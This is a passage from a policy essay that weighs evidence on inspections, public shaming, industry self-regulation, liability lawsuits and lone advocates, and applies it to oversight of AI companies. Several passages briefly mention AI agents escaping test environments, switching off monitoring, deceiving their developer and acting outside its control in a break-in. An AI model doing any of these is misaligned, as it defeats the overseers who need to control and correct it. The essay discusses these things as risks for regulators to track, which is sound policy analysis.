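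In that version, a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73 per cent. Accidents serious enough to bring in an inspector also became rarer. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28 to 48 per cent so, surprisingly, news of a neighbour's penalty apparently reduced violations more than an inspection did. The estimate is less exact than it looks, because regional offices followed the rule loosely and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points. To find the effect of an actual release, Johnson had to multiply the raw difference between neighbours by three or four, which multiplies any error too.

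The published paper equates one press release with 210 inspections, up from at least 40 in the earlier version. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) reports that firms within 50 kilometres improved 75 per cent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them. Combined with the figure of 210, this implies an audience of about 280 firms per release (210 ÷ 0.75). A release's total effect therefore depends heavily on how many similar firms hear the news. Press releases could not replace inspections, because each one reports what an inspector has found.

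*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that bad publicity improved safety at workplaces in areas with strong unions, but not in areas with weak ones. The most likely explanation is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage when they demand safer conditions, and unions help them press the demand.

### Responsible Care

Voluntary programmes are harder to evaluate because firms choose whether to join. In his testimony, Levine gives the example of a voluntary OSHA scheme whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but a low rate is a condition of membership. If 100 average firms adopted the scheme's methods and the methods did nothing, some firms would still have fewer injuries after two years by luck. Only those firms could join, so every member would appear to have improved by using the methods.

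Researchers have studied the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, more carefully. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members, about 180 firms by the late 1990s, to take part.

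The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme demanded little of its members, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Its codes listed more than a hundred management practices but set no pollution targets. A company had to reduce waste continually, for example, but could do so by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the industry association, and no outsider had to check it. The association had never expelled a firm for falling short, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another. It relied on embarrassment, offers of help and meetings where companies that performed better could advise the others.

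King and Lenox write that some scholars expected peer pressure and shared knowledge to improve members' behaviour even without penalties, while economists expected bad performers to join for the reputation without improving. Since members would look alike to outsiders, the programme could even protect a careless firm from scrutiny.

The results support the pessimists, at least on pollution. In one of King and Lenox's two statistical models, members of Responsible Care reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. The other model, which compared the same plants in and out of the programme, showed no significant effect, but few plants had changed status, so it could easily have missed one. The whole industry was getting cleaner at the time. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributes that mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.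 A member company's falling emissions were therefore not proof that Responsible Care worked.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the working-paper version of a 2013 article by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, dealt more directly with the problem that members choose to join. They followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For instance, if Dow Chemical faces strict pollution rules in New Jersey, it has to clean up there anyway, so membership costs it less. If Dow joins for that reason, its Louisiana plant becomes a member because of the rules in New Jersey. Comparing many such plants with those of non-members gives an estimate of the effect of membership itself.

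Members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee any faster than similar plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 per cent, which would cancel about a year of the industry's usual progress. The method assumes that cleaner technology in New Jersey doesn't spread to Louisiana. If it does, the error should make membership look better than it was, so it can't explain the poor result.

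The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants with a similar method and found that the programme did improve members' safety. Members may have followed the parts of the code that served their own interests, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The finding depends on the assumption that pressure to reduce pollution has no direct effect on accidents, which is doubtful if a manager under pressure overhauls the whole plant.

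Responsible Care later became stricter, making independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Research by two professors, King and Lenox, may have contributed. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that gave their research a direct role in reforming the programme. King has an interest in claiming this influence, but the judgement came from a third party. Researchers who criticise a programme can thus help change it, although certification became compulsory only about fifteen years after Responsible Care began.

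### The nuclear operators' institute

Nuclear power has a much stronger voluntary body. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and later that year American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities visits each plant. The team spends about two weeks watching people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the utilities' chief executives learn at a yearly meeting how their plants compare.

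A poor grade costs a utility money, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers it when setting premiums. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can also close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, after which the commission could inspect for itself, and that one case ended in a shutdown. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and the two most senior executives soon left.

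Peer pressure alone doesn't explain INPO's influence, since the chemical companies also met constantly and hoped to shame one another. But they graded themselves, so they had little reliable information to use. At INPO, people who knew how to run a reactor gave the grades, and an insurer and a regulator could act on them. The utilities also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, which the political scientist Joseph Rees described in the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company's future depended on the worst operator.

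American reactors became much more reliable after 1980, and unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from several a year per reactor to fewer than one by the late 1990s. We don't know how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger say this problem is common in concentrated industries. The regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and utilities had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns because a reactor earns more when it runs without interruption. INPO is a well-designed programme with a good record, but the evidence that it worked is much weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution.

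### Promises about eggs

Campaigners for hens began winning promises from food companies without a regulator's backing. From about 2015, groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals concentrated on one company at a time. They first asked it privately to set a date to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refused, they published footage from farms, protested at its restaurants and contacted its executives. When it gave in, they turned to its competitors, who could now agree without putting themselves at a disadvantage. McDonald's promised in September 2015 to stop by 2025, and more than two hundred American companies made similar promises in the next two years.

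McDonald's finished the change in the United States by the end of 2023. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the campaign groups, reports that companies kept nearly nine in ten of the promises due worldwide by 2023. This figure is the campaigners' own, and it counts a small restaurant chain the same as a supermarket. Some of the largest buyers did worse. The grocer Kroger replaced its promise of 100 per cent by 2025 with a target of about 70 per cent by 2030.

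Counting hens avoids the problem of weighting. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from about 6 per cent in 2015 to about 40 per cent in 2024, a large increase, but keeping every promise would have required about 70 per cent. Around ten states also passed laws against cages in this period, so the promises don't account for all of the increase. The laws probably helped the companies that kept their promises, because farms had to build cage-free barns anyway and rivals could no longer undercut them in those states.

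Most companies report their own progress on cage-free eggs. Campaigners publish these reports and name the companies that don't report. A buyer can also ask a farm for a certificate from an outside auditor. The strongest check is the government's count of cage-free hens, because no food company controls it. If companies together claimed more eggs than those hens could lay, someone would notice.

Campaigners could enforce these promises because anyone can tell whether a hen is in a cage. Each promise also had a deadline, and the campaigners were still there to protest if a company missed it. Outsiders had nothing as definite to check in the Responsible Care codes.

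### How much of this applies to AI companies

Inspectors of AI companies could not prove their worth by counting catastrophes. Suppose that five companies each run a 2 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe every year, and that inspections would halve it. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then

without inspections: 0.98⁵⁰ = 36 per cent

with inspections: 0.99⁵⁰ = 61 per cent.

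Ten safe years would be weak evidence that the inspections worked, because they would be less than twice as likely if the inspections worked than if they did nothing. Nuclear operators have the same problem with meltdowns, so they count emergency shutdowns instead. The equivalent for AI might be cases in which agents get out of a test environment or switch off monitoring. But a company that starts looking for such cases will find more of them, just as inspected firms logged more injuries. The California study avoided this problem by using insurance records that inspections didn't affect. An AI regulator would need something similar, such as reports from victims outside the company or activity logs that the developer can't edit.

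METR's refusal of payment removes the conflict of interest that ruined the Gujarat audits, but it does not make METR fully independent. An AI company still decides which evaluators to admit and can decline to invite a critical one back, so an evaluator could be lenient to keep its access. The Gujarat reform took away the plant's control of both the fee and the choice of auditor. A government could do the same for AI, though random assignment is less useful when only a few organisations have the skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an embedded evaluator does. They also think that auditors in a small market have more reputation to protect, but note that concern for reputation has not kept American auditing reliable.

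Inspectors can check some AI assessments by repeating them, but not others. A second team could run the same test for biological-weapons knowledge on the same version of a model and compare scores, which would catch a false or careless report. It wouldn't show whether the test is a good guide to real danger. Pollution inspectors don't have this problem, because the pollution they measure is itself the harm they want to prevent. And no one can repeat a judgement such as "this company would notice if its agents were deceiving it" the way a chemist can repeat a water test.

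Consequences for failure should matter as much for AI as they did in Gujarat. An evaluator's bad report will change a company's behaviour only if it leads to something the company dislikes, such as a delayed release, a lost contract or angry staff. Gujarat's regulator usually punished only extreme violations. That may be less of a fault in AI if most of the danger comes from a few very capable and badly guarded systems, but the regulator would have to recognise those systems in advance. The targeting studies also suggest that a regulator needs to choose well what to inspect. There are so few frontier companies that it could visit all of them, so the choice would be among models, teams and stages of development.

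Shaming one AI company would have a smaller effect on others than in Johnson's study, where one press release reached hundreds of similar workplaces. There are only a few frontier AI companies, and they already watch one another closely. But AI researchers are scarce, which may give them the sort of bargaining power that unions gave workers in Johnson's study. INPO had influence without making its grades public, so full publicity isn't essential. Somebody with power over the company still has to see the result, and a report does little if the company has redacted the part that would alarm its board or regulator.

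An AI company's promises also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. "We will give this evaluator access to internal models by March" resembles a promise about cages, since the evaluator can say in March whether it happened. "We will apply appropriate safeguards" resembles the Responsible Care codes. Campaigners need little more than persistence to enforce the first kind. But the promises that are easiest to check may not reduce the risk much, because a company can grant access and still ignore the evaluator's findings.

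Peer review would be the hardest part of INPO to copy. In 1979 American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they could lend one another engineers without helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and a reviewer on loan from a rival would see valuable secrets. One company's disaster could hurt them all, as it could the utilities, but their shared interest in preventing it would have to outweigh what each gains by getting ahead. An AI version of INPO would probably need permanent staff who work for none of the companies, and a regulator to call when a company ignores them.

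## Studies of liability law, and lawsuits against AI companies

Individuals can use liability law, because an injured person can sue with the help of one lawyer. An advocate who wants inspectors in AI companies, by contrast, has to persuade a legislature or the companies themselves. Liability may also prevent harm without a trial, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to avoid it.

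### Why paying for harm should prevent it

In theory, a liable firm takes any precaution that costs less than the damages it can expect to avoid. Suppose an AI company's system has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and that extra monitoring would cut the chance to 2 per cent. The expected saving is

(0.05 − 0.02) × $100 million = $3 million a year.

If the monitoring costs $2 million a year, the company buys it. But the company may not expect to pay for all the harm:

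| Situation | Company's expected saving | Does it buy the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | $3.0 million | Yes |
| It has only $50 million to lose | $1.5 million | No |
| Victims can prove the cause in 40% of cases | $1.2 million | No |
| An insurer pays 80% and charges the same premium either way | $0.6 million | No |

Insurance doesn't have to weaken the incentive to buy monitoring if the insurer can check that the monitoring is in place. In the last case, the monitoring saves the insurer $2.4 million a year, so the insurer can offer a discount of $1.5 million and still gain. The company then saves $2.1 million and buys the monitoring.

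Mello, Studdert and colleagues (2007), in *Who Pays for Medical Errors?*, examined 465 injuries caused by hospital care and found that the hospitals bore only 22 per cent of the costs. Others, such as patients and their health insurers, bore the rest. Nora Freeman Engstrom, reviewing the research for Jotwell, an online law journal, notes that only about 2 per cent of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims goes unpaid. Malpractice insurance is also widespread, and a doctor's claims record rarely changes the premium.

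For liability to improve care, doctors must also believe that careful work keeps them out of court. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, describe this as a signal-to-noise ratio. If patients often sue careful doctors and seldom sue careless ones, doctors learn little from lawsuits about what to do differently. Many doctors also don't know the law in their own state and rely on rumours and anecdotes.

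### Damage caps and standards of care

Between 2003 and 2005, five American states (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) capped the compensation that patients could win for losses such as pain and suffering. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zabinski and Black compared changes in patient safety in those states with changes in 26 states that adopted no cap in those years. They tracked 22 kinds of complication that good hospital care can often prevent. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that Zabinski and Black's working paper found that malpractice payouts per doctor fell 31 per cent after the caps and these complications rose 16 per cent.

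This supports the theory, but with only five states that adopted caps, something else they had in common could explain the rise. Zabinski and Black concede that another change in health care or regulation may be the cause. They also found that safety worsened gradually, which is consistent with hospitals slowly letting their precautions lapse but also leaves more time for other causes to act.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) found almost no effect from caps on damages. It used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to measure deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, avoidable hospital admissions, cancer screening and injuries to mothers during childbirth. Within the study's margin of error, having no cap reduced hospital deaths by at most 2 per cent. This conflicts less than it seems to with Zabinski and Black's study, which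 found that the additional mistakes were usually not serious enough to kill anyone.

Frakes and Jena also studied a change in how American courts judge doctors. Courts had traditionally compared doctors with other local doctors, and many states later switched to a national standard. Care improved substantially where the national standard was higher than local practice, and didn't get worse where it was lower. In the published version, Frakes and Jena (2016) write more cautiously that quality "may improve" when the legal standard is raised.

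They explain the contrast by noting that malpractice law mostly requires doctors to do what other doctors do. Higher damages make it costlier to fall below that standard, but they give a doctor who already meets it little reason to do more, however large they are. A higher standard would require that doctor to change.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020), a review of the whole field covering 37 studies, appears to favour the sceptics. Of the 20 studies that measured deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Of the 16 studies of obstetrics, nine found no link and seven found limited evidence of one.

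These counts probably understate the effect of liability. Sage and Underhill point out that 21 of the studies measured liability risk by factors such as the number of claims or the price of insurance. Bad care leads to more claims, so places with many lawsuits may have worse care even if the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful. Needleman objects that a small study can miss a real effect. He says that in all but one of the studies of legal reforms, the estimates were consistent with worse care where liability was lower. If liability had no effect, about half the estimates should point the other way. But many of these studies examined the same few reforms, so they aren't independent, and Needleman was arguing for a change to California's cap. The evidence as a whole suggests a modest effect on the quality of care and little or none on deaths.

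The finding about standards is the most useful for AI. If courts ask only whether a developer did what its competitors do, liability may bring the worst companies up to the industry's usual practice, but it won't improve that practice. Outside medicine, American judges have more freedom to criticise a whole industry. In the 1932 case of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*, an appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few owners had yet adopted radios. A court could similarly find that every AI company monitors its agents too little, and could do so more easily if a statute or a respected technical standard already described adequate monitoring. The people who draft such standards may therefore influence lawsuits years later.

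### Old aircraft

Liability can also change the behaviour of the people who use a product. In 1994 the US Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Manufacturers had faced lawsuits over planes built decades earlier, and Cessna, one of the largest, had stopped making small planes. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was no longer liable.

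Because a manufacturer can do little to an 18-year-old plane, a change in accidents at that age, beyond the gradual effects of ageing, probably comes from the owner or pilot. In Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok reports that the probability of an accident fell by 13.6 per cent. Owners and pilots who could no longer sue the manufacturer flew these planes less, especially at night, and more often wore seat belts and filed flight plans. Accidents that did not involve mechanical failure, the kind pilots can do most to prevent, fell notably.

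Much of the improvement came from people flying less, which is a loss for those who wanted to fly. In their earlier paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) showed that accidents per mile flown in the older planes fell only slightly, if at all. The study also holds the manufacturer's precautions fixed by design, so it can't show whether liability makes manufacturers build safer planes, the question that matters most for AI developers.

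High liability costs may also have kept dangerous planes in the air. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986 and cut sales of new small aircraft by 90 per cent. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent over the next two decades. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which crash more often.

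Both problems could occur with AI. A business that can always blame the developer may supervise its coding agent less carefully. If liability makes a well-guarded model expensive, some customers will choose a cheaper one with weaker safeguards, or download an open-weight model and run it themselves. These users are in the position of the pilots. A company can do much less to protect itself when someone else's agent breaks into its systems, so making the developer pay in that case does little to make the victim less careful.

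### Medical implants

Lawsuits can scare off companies that did nothing to cause the harm. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had sold Vitek a polymer, because it still had money. Other suppliers of polymers and silicone concluded that the implant business, a small part of their sales, was not worth the risk, and many withdrew.

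Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, excluding the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by 36 per cent relative to the rest. American firms suffered more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. This is good evidence that reduced access to materials caused the fall, because a general loss of confidence in implants would have hurt both groups alike. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

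The same researchers found a milder effect when companies were sued over their own products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. When patients sued a company, it introduced about 40 per cent fewer new products of the kind at issue while the litigation lasted, usually about seven years, and then recovered. Its other product lines did not slow down. Devices introduced by these companies after the litigation caused fewer and less severe injuries. Some of this improvement may be chance, since the largest lawsuits follow unusually bad products and the next product would probably have been better anyway. But the companies also seem to have put more of their research into safety.

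Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where what happened with implants could happen again. A frontier AI company resembles DuPont because it sells one general product to thousands of small businesses that couldn't pay a large judgment. After a few lawsuits, it might refuse to let its model be used for, say, medical advice. Some patients would lose a useful service, but a safety advocate might count the withdrawal as a success. DuPont's own patenting did not slow, and liability of this kind affects where companies sell AI much more than how fast they develop it.

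### How anaesthesia became safer

Anaesthetists used lawsuits to learn what was going wrong in anaesthesia. According to *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999), by the early 1980s American anaesthetists accounted for 3 per cent of insured doctors but 11 per cent of the money paid to injured patients. Their insurance premiums rose sharply. In 1982 ABC Television broadcast *The Deep Sleep*, a programme about anaesthetic accidents. Ellison Pierce, who became president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists in 1984, started several safety projects, one of which collected insurers' files on claims that had been settled or decided.

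Severe anaesthetic accidents were so rare that no single hospital saw enough of them to find a pattern, but the insurers' files held cases from the whole country. The first 900 cases included 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. The researchers concluded that doctors should give adrenaline earlier in such emergencies. Many of the deaths and brain injuries in the files began with breathing problems, such as a tube placed in the gullet instead of the windpipe. Two new monitors could reveal these problems within minutes. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath.

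Harvard's nine teaching hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring patients under anesthesia in 1985. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986), which announced them, gives the growth of lawsuits and insurance premiums as one reason. The national society of anesthesiologists adopted its own standards in 1986, and insurers then offered discounts to doctors who followed them. The discounts in Massachusetts were 15 to 20 per cent at first, and *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) lists similar ones in states from Alabama to Wisconsin. Louisiana's main insurer for doctors required pulse oximeters.

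Claims became fewer and less severe. Death and brain damage made up 56 per cent of claims from the 1970s and 31 per cent of those from the early 1990s. Cheney warns that this could partly reflect more claims for minor injuries, although falling premiums suggest that severe accidents became rarer. He also notes that claims from inadequate ventilation fell, while those from difficult intubation stayed about level. This is consistent with the new monitors having worked, because they can detect inadequate ventilation but do little to prevent injuries from difficult intubation.

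Better evidence is hard to find. A US government review, *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, describes 11 major accidents in more than a million operations at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Only one happened after the standards took effect, but with so few accidents the difference was not statistically significant. In 1993 Jakob Møller and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to care with or without a pulse oximeter. Doctors with oximeters noticed low oxygen far more often, but their patients did not have significantly fewer complications or deaths overall. The trial was too small to detect a change in accidents as rare as those at Harvard.

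Massachusetts had six reported claims for injuries from lack of oxygen in the second half of 1987, and none involved a doctor in the monitoring programme. But the doctors who joined first may already have been the most careful. The two accounts also disagree about the earlier period. Turpin gives six to eight such claims a year, while Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, counts 27 in the 18 months to the end of 1986. Pierce gave much of the credit to standards and monitors, but listed better training and better organised departments as other possible causes and admitted that "we may never know the precise reasons."

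Liability alone doesn't explain why anaesthesia changed so much, because other specialties went through the same malpractice crisis. In Massachusetts, several specialties offered safety programmes in return for lower premiums, and the insurer accepted only the anaesthetists' offer. The anaesthetists had an affordable new technology, data showing where to use it, and leaders who sat on the same few committees. Pierce and his colleagues probably brought the standards forward by some years and made them more uniform, but without soaring premiums they would have had much more trouble getting busy doctors to listen.

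### Lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers

In the best-known lawsuits against AI companies, parents blame a chatbot for a child's death or injury. On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. OpenAI announced the same day that it would introduce parental controls. On September 2 it promised them within a month, and it released them on September 29. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, block ChatGPT during set hours, and receive a warning if the system detected signs of acute distress.

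The sequence looks like cause and effect, but OpenAI was under other pressure in the same weeks:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 4 | OpenAI says it is working on better detection of emotional distress |
| August 14 | Reuters reports that Meta's internal rules allowed romantic chats between its chatbots and children |
| August 25 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children |
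| August 26 | The Raines sue, *The New York Times* tells their son's story, and OpenAI announces parental controls |
| September 11 | The Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children |
| September 16 | Matthew Raine testifies in the Senate, and OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages |
| September 29 | OpenAI releases the parental controls |
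| October 13 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |

A company can't design parental controls in an afternoon, so OpenAI had probably already done some of the work, as it said on September 2, or had started when reporters asked it about the case. The lawsuit and the newspaper story also depended on each other, because the story used documents from the suit and brought it to public attention. Most plausibly, the Raines and the publicity around them led OpenAI to introduce the controls sooner and made it much harder for the company to drop them. OpenAI's product plans from July 2025 would show how many months sooner the controls came because of the Raines, and a court could order the company to hand over such plans.

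In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company announced new protections for minors the same day, including a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline. Two Texas families sued in December 2024, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls, which it released in March 2025. Texas's attorney general had opened an investigation in the same week as the December announcement. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, and more families sued in September.

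On October 29, 2025, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters by November 25, a step well beyond its earlier measures. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits. That omission proves little, because a defendant has good reason not to say that a lawsuit forced it to act. Legislation may also have influenced the decision, since two senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban AI companions for minors, and California's law was due to take effect in January. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

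Meta provides a rough comparison. No family had sued it over a teenager's death linked to its chatbots, yet it tightened the chatbots' rules for teenagers two weeks after the Reuters report and announced parental controls in October 2025. Press coverage and official attention were apparently enough to make it act. But Meta may also have been responding to the risk of a suit like the Raines', since liability is supposed to deter companies before anyone sues them.

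The companies gave up fairly little. Character.AI's chief executive said that under-18s were less than 10 per cent of its users, and OpenAI's controls worked only if the teenager agreed to link accounts. The teenager could also end the link, though the parent would be told. The controls did change practice, but nobody has measured whether they prevented deaths. The potential benefit is large, because OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

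### The states sue, and insurers withdraw

State governments began suing OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued in June and eight other state attorneys general followed on October 14, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

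As a plaintiff, a state has advantages over a grieving family. It can afford years of litigation and is less likely to accept a private settlement. If it sues over misleading claims about safety, it generally doesn't have to prove what caused a particular death, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of liability lawsuits. It can also ask a court to order changes in how the product works.

California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns a different sort of harm, the break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit came too late to have caused the changes OpenAI made right after the break-in, and by early December it was too recent to have caused many others.

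Insurers have mostly responded to AI by trying to avoid covering it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover since January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that insurers could cover a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single mistake by an AI developer that caused thousands of losses at once.

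An exclusion leaves a company to pay for its own mistakes, which should make it more careful if it has the money. It also removes an insurer that might have checked the company's precautions, as insurers did with anaesthetists. Most of these exclusions apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, which may now press developers to accept the risk by contract or prove that their models are safe. A few start-ups, such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, have begun to sell cover to companies that pass an audit of their AI agents. This is closer to how insurers treated anaesthetists, but the start-ups have very few past claims to help them learn which precautions work.

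### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

Liability law is fairly well suited to the chatbot cases because the victims are identifiable, the company can pay, and the chat logs record what the system said. According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If such harms continue, the company and its insurers will learn from further claims whether the safeguards are working.

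A catastrophe would be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The expected benefit is

to everyone: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

to the company: 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year.

Half a billion dollars would still pay for a lot of testing, so some incentive remains. But a company that caused such a disaster would lose most of its value even if nobody could sue it, so liability adds less to the incentive than that. Executives who think the true chance of one is a hundred times smaller would also spend a hundred times less.

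The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident. If an accident causes $10 million of harm, and the same carelessness had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the court would add $100 million in punitive damages. The company would then pay for the risk before a disaster left it unable to pay. However, someone would have to convince the court that the chance was 1 in 10,000, and there is no record of past disasters from which to calculate it. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A legislature could address the risk in other ways, such as requiring AI developers to insure one another, as American nuclear reactor owners already must. If the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's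 own insurance, every owner must contribute up to a fixed sum, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors.

Lawsuits may also draw effort away from rarer dangers. A legal department facing a dozen suits over harm to teenagers will ask for more work on protecting them, and the engineers who do it might otherwise have tested whether agents can escape from a test environment. Some of the work helps with both, since keeping good logs and investigating incidents quickly prepares a company for either kind of harm. California's case could do more to address the rarer dangers, because it concerns agents that acted outside their developer's control, and the damage was small enough for the company to pay. If OpenAI has to disclose what its staff knew about those agents before July, other developers and their insurers would learn which warnings to take seriously, much as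 the anaesthetists did from their insurers' files.

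## Historical cases of single advocates and of technologies held back

Histories of famous advocates can sometimes show whether one particular person made a difference, because surviving letters and minutes reveal what everyone else intended at the time. Average effects measured in factories and hospitals can't show this. The useful questions about each advocate are what changed, how soon, what else contributed, and who would have acted differently in that person's place.

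### Leo Szilard and the atomic bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realised that it might make a bomb possible, and told few people. In January 1939 physicists learned that a German chemist had split the uranium atom, which made a chain reaction much easier to imagine. Szilard decided to ask the physicists most likely to think of it to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the idea independently within about a week.

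Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his fission results, but his plan for secrecy failed because one team, Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused to go along. That team published two papers in March and April, the second of which showed that a chain reaction was feasible. On April 29 German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a project immediately afterwards.

Szilard later helped keep two other findings secret. Fermi found that graphite worked well in a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, so they depended on scarce heavy water, most of it from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In May 1940, the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft article on how to make what is now called plutonium, and agreed to delay publishing it.

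Ord's details suggest that the counterfactual effect was modest. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently didn't notice, so they might have missed Fermi's as well. The Germans also worked out the plutonium idea independently in July 1940, two months after Turner wrote to Szilard. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a case study by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

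Szilard also pushed in the opposite direction. Fearing a German bomb, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt set up a committee. The American programme spent only about $15 million over the next three years, then more than a hundred times as much over the three years after that. The increase owed a good deal to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who flew over from Britain to ask why the Americans had ignored a British report on the bomb. The committee's head had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Ord credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the government involved at all, while Grace finds that the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration.

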